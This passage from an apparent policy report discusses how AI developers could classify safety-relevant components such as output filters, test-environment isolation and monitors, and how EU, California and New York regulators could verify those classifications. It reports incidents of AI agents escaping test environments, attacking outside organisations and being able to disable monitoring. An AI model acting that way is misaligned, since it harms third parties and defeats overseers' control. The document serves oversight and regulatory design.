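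A chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose a user asks 40 questions over a month, each of which a biology student might ask. The model is right to answer each one, the filter is right to pass each answer, and no single day's activity justifies an alert, but together the answers give the user serious help with a weapon.

Management decisions can interact too. For example, customers might complain every day about harmless answers that the filter blocked, while almost nobody reports a harmful answer that got through. The team that adjusts the filter's threshold responds by loosening it a little each month. After a year, the filter catches far fewer harmful answers than it did in its original tests, although no equipment has broken and everyone has done their job.

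Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, analysts diagram the people and devices that control a process and the information each one receives. They then ask how a control action could be unsafe. A person or device might omit it, take it when it is harmful, take it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

Her objection is convincing against a list that contains only physical parts and software, but the functions-first method does not require such a list. A developer can also classify a control process, such as changing the filter's threshold, and the information that the process depends on. In this case the entry would require regular tests with harmful requests, so that the team learns of both kinds of error, and approval from someone who is not responsible for customer complaints. The 40 questions would need their own function, perhaps "recognise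 dangerous projects that extend over many conversations", and someone would then have to find a component that can perform it.

A control process has no meaningful failure rate, so the developer would have to classify it by the severity of the possible harm and by how quickly someone could correct a mistake. Classification also cannot reveal an interaction that nobody has thought of. Someone has to find the interaction, through Leveson's kind of analysis or by attacking the complete system, before anyone can assign a class to the process that controls it.

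### Working with poor probabilities

AI developers have little data comparable to the decades of records that reactor operators have on how often pumps and valves fail. The failure rates of AI components can also change suddenly. A filter that misses 5 percent of harmful answers today might miss nearly all of those produced by a jailbreak published tomorrow. Nobody knows how many people will seriously try to make a weapon, either.

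OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from biological and other weapons. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines from September 2026, acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A precise estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would therefore deserve considerable suspicion.

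Uncertain probabilities are a strong objection to a purely risk-informed classification, but a much weaker one to fixed rules. Without knowing failure rates, the developer can still judge how severe the harm would be if a component failed, whether anything else would prevent it, and how much time people would have to respond. Those judgments would put weight security in the top class straight away. If they leave a component on the boundary between two classes, the developer can choose the higher one, as ONR expects when figures are uncertain.

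Rough numbers can then show which uncertainties matter. In the invented example, the developer may not know whether the filter misses 5 percent or 50 percent of the harmful answers that get past the model. The filter's class is high either way, because removing it would let at least 50 more harmful answers through. But the exact figure may well determine whether the chatbot is safe enough to release, since five to 50 harmful answers would reach users even with the filter working.

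## How could a regulator verify an AI developer's classification?

Most checks that nuclear regulators use would also work on an AI developer's list of safety-relevant components. The developer would first have to write that list, which no law in the EU, California or New York requires. Officials have new powers to demand documents and, in the EU, to examine models directly, but the other arrangements they would need are still proposals.

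### What officials can demand today

The EU has the strongest powers. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the Act requires, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint outside experts for this and demand access to the model. Under *Article 101*, a developer that refuses or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

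The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules for these evaluations. Officials' access may include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Officials can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the officials' activity, where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. This makes it harder for the developer to learn which parts they test.

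The AI Office has had these powers since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it prefers to start with technical discussions and use formal powers when discussions are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

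The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after models they were testing attacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and that legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. The Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI had not released one of the two models it was testing. A regulator that can examine only released models would miss some of the components that matter most during development.

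The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, relies on disclosure and does not give officials the power to test a model. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new or substantially modified model. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

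New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law. But New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to enforce the act, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this office can make rules. The office might be able to require a list of components without a new statute, although a developer could argue in court that such a rule went beyond the act.

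| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Enforceable since August 2 | In force since January 1 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| **What developers provide** | Documentation, and any information needed to assess compliance | Published framework and a report on each model | The same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| **Direct testing by officials** | Yes, including access to weights and source code | The act relies on disclosure | The act relies on disclosure and future rules |
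| **List of components and their classes** | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The Commission could use Article 91 to ask how much a developer relies on each safeguard. The developer would have to answer, but it might not have worked this out before being asked. An explanation written to satisfy a regulator is weaker evidence than a classification that engineers already use to decide how strictly to test each part.

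### Reviewing the method

To review a developer's classification method, a regulator would need a written scheme listing the events the developer considered, the safety functions that follow from them, the rules for assigning classes, and who applies those rules. Published safety policies contain some of this, but they usually only name the safeguards.

The reviewer could then ask for worked examples of awkward cases, as nuclear regulators do. For AI these might include a filter that several products share, a monitor built from the model it supervises, and a safeguard that a partner company operates on its own computers.

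As in nuclear reviews, a reviewer should look most closely at the list of events. The chatbot example began with users who wanted help with a weapon, so it would not have led anyone to classify the barrier between a test environment and the internet. Such a barrier failed at OpenAI in July 2026, before any customer was involved. The reviewer should therefore check that the list covers training and testing as well as public use.

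### Switching a safeguard off

An AI regulator could test a component's importance more directly than a nuclear regulator can. A tester can run a separate copy of a chatbot without its filter, send it the same harmful requests and count how many more harmful answers come out. Nuclear engineers estimate a component's importance with a model, because they can't disable a reactor's emergency cooling to see what happens. The EU's rules seem to allow such tests on AI systems, since they let officials inspect and modify the state of the system during an evaluation.

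Even a test of 100 harmful requests can be informative. In the invented chatbot example, 0.5 percent of harmful requests succeed if the filter and the refusal training fail independently, and 5 percent succeed if they fail on the same requests. A tester who sends 100 harmful requests to the complete system has about a 61 percent chance of getting no harmful answers in the first case, but less than a 1 percent chance in the second. Getting none would therefore be good evidence that the two safeguards' failures do not overlap that much.

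The result depends on the quality of the attacks, because a determined attacker may find a disguise that the testers did not try. Some components need a different kind of test. Officials could use an unannounced drill to check the procedure for withdrawing a model, and an authorised break-in attempt to check the security of the model's weights.

### Finding components that nobody listed

An inspector could find omissions in the chatbot's list by following one request from the user's screen to the model and back, and checking whether every program that handles it is on the list.

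That takes three kinds of record:

- **The code** contains the filters and the connections between them.
- **The deployment settings** determine whether each filter is on, how strict it is and what happens if it stops working. A developer might have loosened a filter for one large customer, for example, which an inspector who read only the code would not discover.
- **The training records** contain the data, rewards and penalties that shaped the model. They would reveal a mistake like Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning.

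The Commission could probably obtain all three by combining its powers to demand access and information. But the access power covers the general-purpose model, and account checks or filters may belong to the product around it. The rules mention the hosting infrastructure, which helps, but a developer might dispute how far they extend. Officials in California and New York would have to work mainly from what developers publish or report.

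### Building a reference list

Nuclear reviewers compare an applicant's table with lists drawn from earlier plants. No such list exists for AI, but a regulator could start one using incidents. For each incident, it would record which safety function failed, which component should have performed that function, and how important the developer had considered that component.

Several recent events would already provide entries. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes how three Anthropic models breached real organisations because a configuration error had left their test environments connected to the internet. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

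| Event | Possible entry on the reference list |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face** | Barriers between test environments and the internet |
| **Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests** | Network settings of test environments, and the check on them before each test |
| **OpenAI's internal agents could disable monitoring** | Permissions that protect a monitor from the agents it watches |
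| **A training penalty at Google reached the model's written reasoning** | Settings that determine which text a reward or penalty applies to |

The isolation of test environments failed at two leading developers, which is a good reason to put isolation in a high safety class when a developer tests a model's hacking skills.

Mandatory reports will supply only some of the entries in the reference list, because the laws focus on severe events. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the state's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control that causes death or injury. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether a similar event would count might depend on the developer's view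 of that risk. A useful list would need reports of near misses as well as disasters, because smaller failures can give warning, as they did at Salem, where single breakers failed before both failed together.

A regulator could also compare a developer's list with those that other developers have submitted. It would have nothing to compare with the first list, but by the fifth it might notice that the other four developers had all listed the setting that decides whether a chatbot keeps answering when its filter stops working, and ask the fifth why it had not. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for safety cases. An official or accredited body would check each case, and a registry would store the checked versions so that overseers could compare systems and trace changes.

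Agreement between developers would be weak evidence that their lists of safety-relevant components were complete. Developers hire from the same pool of engineers and read the same research, so they may all overlook the same component. Reactor designers often left out the same kinds of fault.

AI technology also changes faster than reactors do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and reports that critics of the comparison point to AI's fast and uncertain development. Hatz replies that nuclear history can supply concepts and warnings even where its policies would not transfer. The critics' point is a good reason to organise a reference list by function, since a function such as "withhold dangerous help" will probably outlast any particular filter.

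### Which updates should reopen a classification?

A classification is valid only for the version its assessors considered, so a developer that changes its system every week needs a rule for when to reassess the classification. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model. The developer decides which modifications are substantial and explains in its framework how it does so.

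A numerical rule would be easier to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a hypothetical model. The example safety case allows for a year of improvement in how people use the model and a limited amount of further training, measured relative to the computing used for the original training. Once either limit is reached, the developer must write a new case.

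That rule suits an argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, because more computing usually makes a model more capable. But it would miss many changes to safeguards, such as loosening a filter, which takes no training. If 50 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each were enough to undo refusal training, they would amount to only one 400-millionth of a training text of 20 trillion tokens.

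A rule based on the reasons for each class would work better. The developer could reassess a component when:

- it changes the component, or a setting that affects the component's safety function;
- it changes or removes another component that would prevent the same harm;
- the model gains a new tool, such as internet access, or a new group of users;
- a test or an incident contradicts an assumption behind the class.

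Most updates would then need only a short record and an automatic test. Products built on another company's model are the difficult cases. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without the product developer's control or knowledge. The developer cannot reassess a change it does not know about, so the supplier would have to notify it of each update.

### Safety cases for AI

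A regulator could also use a developer's safety case to find out which components matter. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as having four parts: the objectives a system must meet to count as safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the conditions under which the arguments hold. In their sketch, the objective is to keep the annual probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million. The developer writes the case before a major decision, someone else reviews it, and the board or a regulator then decides.

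A good safety argument makes clear what it depends on. If deleting the sentence about a chatbot's filter means the argument no longer shows that the chatbot is safe, the filter belongs in a high class. A reviewer could go through the whole argument this way and compare the results with the developer's classification.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. They object that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft's safety, for example, depends on decisions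 made throughout its design, and test flights provide only part of the evidence.

The York researchers also ask who decides which hazards count. Some AI proposals consider only catastrophes, defined as events that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The researchers doubt that a model pursuing the wrong goal is a hazard only when the expected damage is that large. If the developer alone sets the threshold, a regulator may receive a convincing argument that covers too few hazards.

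The criticism is persuasive where a safety case starts with the finished model, because a reviewer would learn little about the data filter or the training settings. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who acknowledge that a case can also inform the decision to begin training. Neither side has much evidence that its approach works. The York paper illustrates its approach with a worked example rather than a real system, and Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work in any industry.

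The York researchers recommend a hazard log, a running record of each danger and what the developer did about it. A regulator could use the dates in the log to tell whether engineers classified a component before they designed it or only when someone asked. The researchers also compare the capability levels in developers' policies to the safety integrity levels in industrial standards. The comparison is loose, because an integrity level applies to a safety function and a capability level applies to a whole model. They suggest industry standards for the hazards or subcomponents behind each capability level, which would come closer to classifying components.

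### Outside auditors

No American law yet requires an outside audit of an advanced AI model. California considered mandatory audits in 2024, but SB 53 focuses on transparency instead (Silberman and Craig, 2025). Under that law and the RAISE Act, large developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they can comply by reporting that none did.

In June 2026, members of Congress published a draft that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July, but neither proposal is law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy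 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors released an outline in November that would leave more protective state laws in force.

The standard an auditor applies limits what an audit can find. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own policy will not notice a component the policy leaves out. Audits twice a year would also miss most releases of a product that changes every month, unless the auditor reviewed the record of changes as well as the current version.

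Independence is a problem wherever the company chooses and pays its reviewer, as with Britain's offshore verifiers. The EU avoids part of this problem because the Commission appoints the experts who evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission considers any ownership, staff or management they share with developers, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, and a strict ban might leave too few experts. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even smaller than the AI Office's own small team.

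Large developers will share the cost of administering New York's disclosure rules, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. A regulator could fund audits with a similar charge and hire the auditors itself, so that no developer would choose its own. The act does not provide for this.

Secrecy matters more for AI than for most industrial equipment, because a detailed list of safety-relevant components would help attackers and every extra copy of the weights could be stolen. The EU requires its experts to protect confidential information and considers their security arrangements before appointing them. A regulator could also read the most sensitive entries on the developer's premises and publish only the components' functions and types.

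### Checks after the event

An accident may lead an investigator to verify a classification that nobody verified beforehand. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

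California based its case on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests, although the public had heard of only 27. No court has yet tested these allegations, and the law may not have required OpenAI to disclose the other incidents. If the figures are right, the investigation uncovered about three times as many incidents as the public knew about, which is a strong argument against relying on disclosure alone.

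The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, as well as civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The order would probably matter more. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, although a court might count violations differently.

A component list could help a court in such a case. If OpenAI had classified the barrier around its test environment, the court could compare the barrier's class with how the company had built and tested it. Without a list, lawyers and engineers have to reconstruct how much the company relied on the barrier.

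Developers might hesitate to write that list, because a document that calls a component vital and admits its weaknesses could become evidence against them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that good records help a careful company show that it acted reasonably. The paper also points out that American courts do not always accept common practice as a defence. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, although few tugs carried one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a court might expect a developer to protect a component that others had shown to be vital. Legislators could remove the advantage of keeping no records by requiring every large developer to have a list.

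Regulators can also learn of errors from whistleblowers and from companies that build products on another developer's model. The AI Office has a separate channel for each, and the one for whistleblowers is anonymous. An engineer who knows that a filter has been off for a month could report it long before an inspector would find out.

### Three possible designs

A legislature that wanted verified classifications could adapt any of the three designs below, which come from other industries. None is yet used for the components of general-purpose AI systems.

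| Design | Who decides what is on the list | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer classifies and the regulator samples** | Developer | A written scheme, and access to code, settings and training records | Inspectors may miss components that nobody listed |
| **The regulator publishes a minimum list** | Regulator for the minimum, developer for the rest | Incident reports and lists from several developers | The list goes out of date, and developers may add nothing to it |
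| **An independent verifier reviews the list** | Developer, after the verifier's comments | Qualified people whom the developer does not choose | There are few such people, and more outsiders learn secrets |

The first design makes the best use of the developer's knowledge and would need fewer staff than nuclear experience suggests. A reactor has tens of thousands of components, but an AI developer's list might have a few hundred entries. Suppose it had 200 and each took two hours to review. The regulator could review every entry, rather than a sample, in 400 hours. If each monthly update required 20 entries to be reviewed again, that would add 480 hours a year. Reviewing ten developers' lists would take about 8,800 hours in the first year, or five to six full-time reviewers.

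Those figures are invented and leave out attacks on the complete system, which could take much longer. But they suggest that finding people with the right skills would be harder than finding the hours. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the AI Office reached that size, it would spend a small part of its time reviewing lists.

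A minimum list would protect best against a developer that overlooks or ignores an obvious component. It should name functions and leave the choice of device to the developer, because a rule that required one kind of filter could discourage a better one. The regulator would also have to say that the list is incomplete, or developers might treat it as all they have to do.

The verifier is most useful where the regulator lacks expertise, and can look for omissions while engineers are still designing the system. The developer would have to record any advice it rejected, as in the offshore industry.

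The three designs are compatible. A regulator could begin with a minimum list of perhaps ten functions, some of them drawn from recent incidents, and require developers to classify the components that perform each one. It could then appoint verifiers for the few developers with the most capable models. Approval in advance would make sense mainly when a developer wanted to lower the class of a component that protects against mass casualties. Those requests should be rare enough that even a small office could examine each one.
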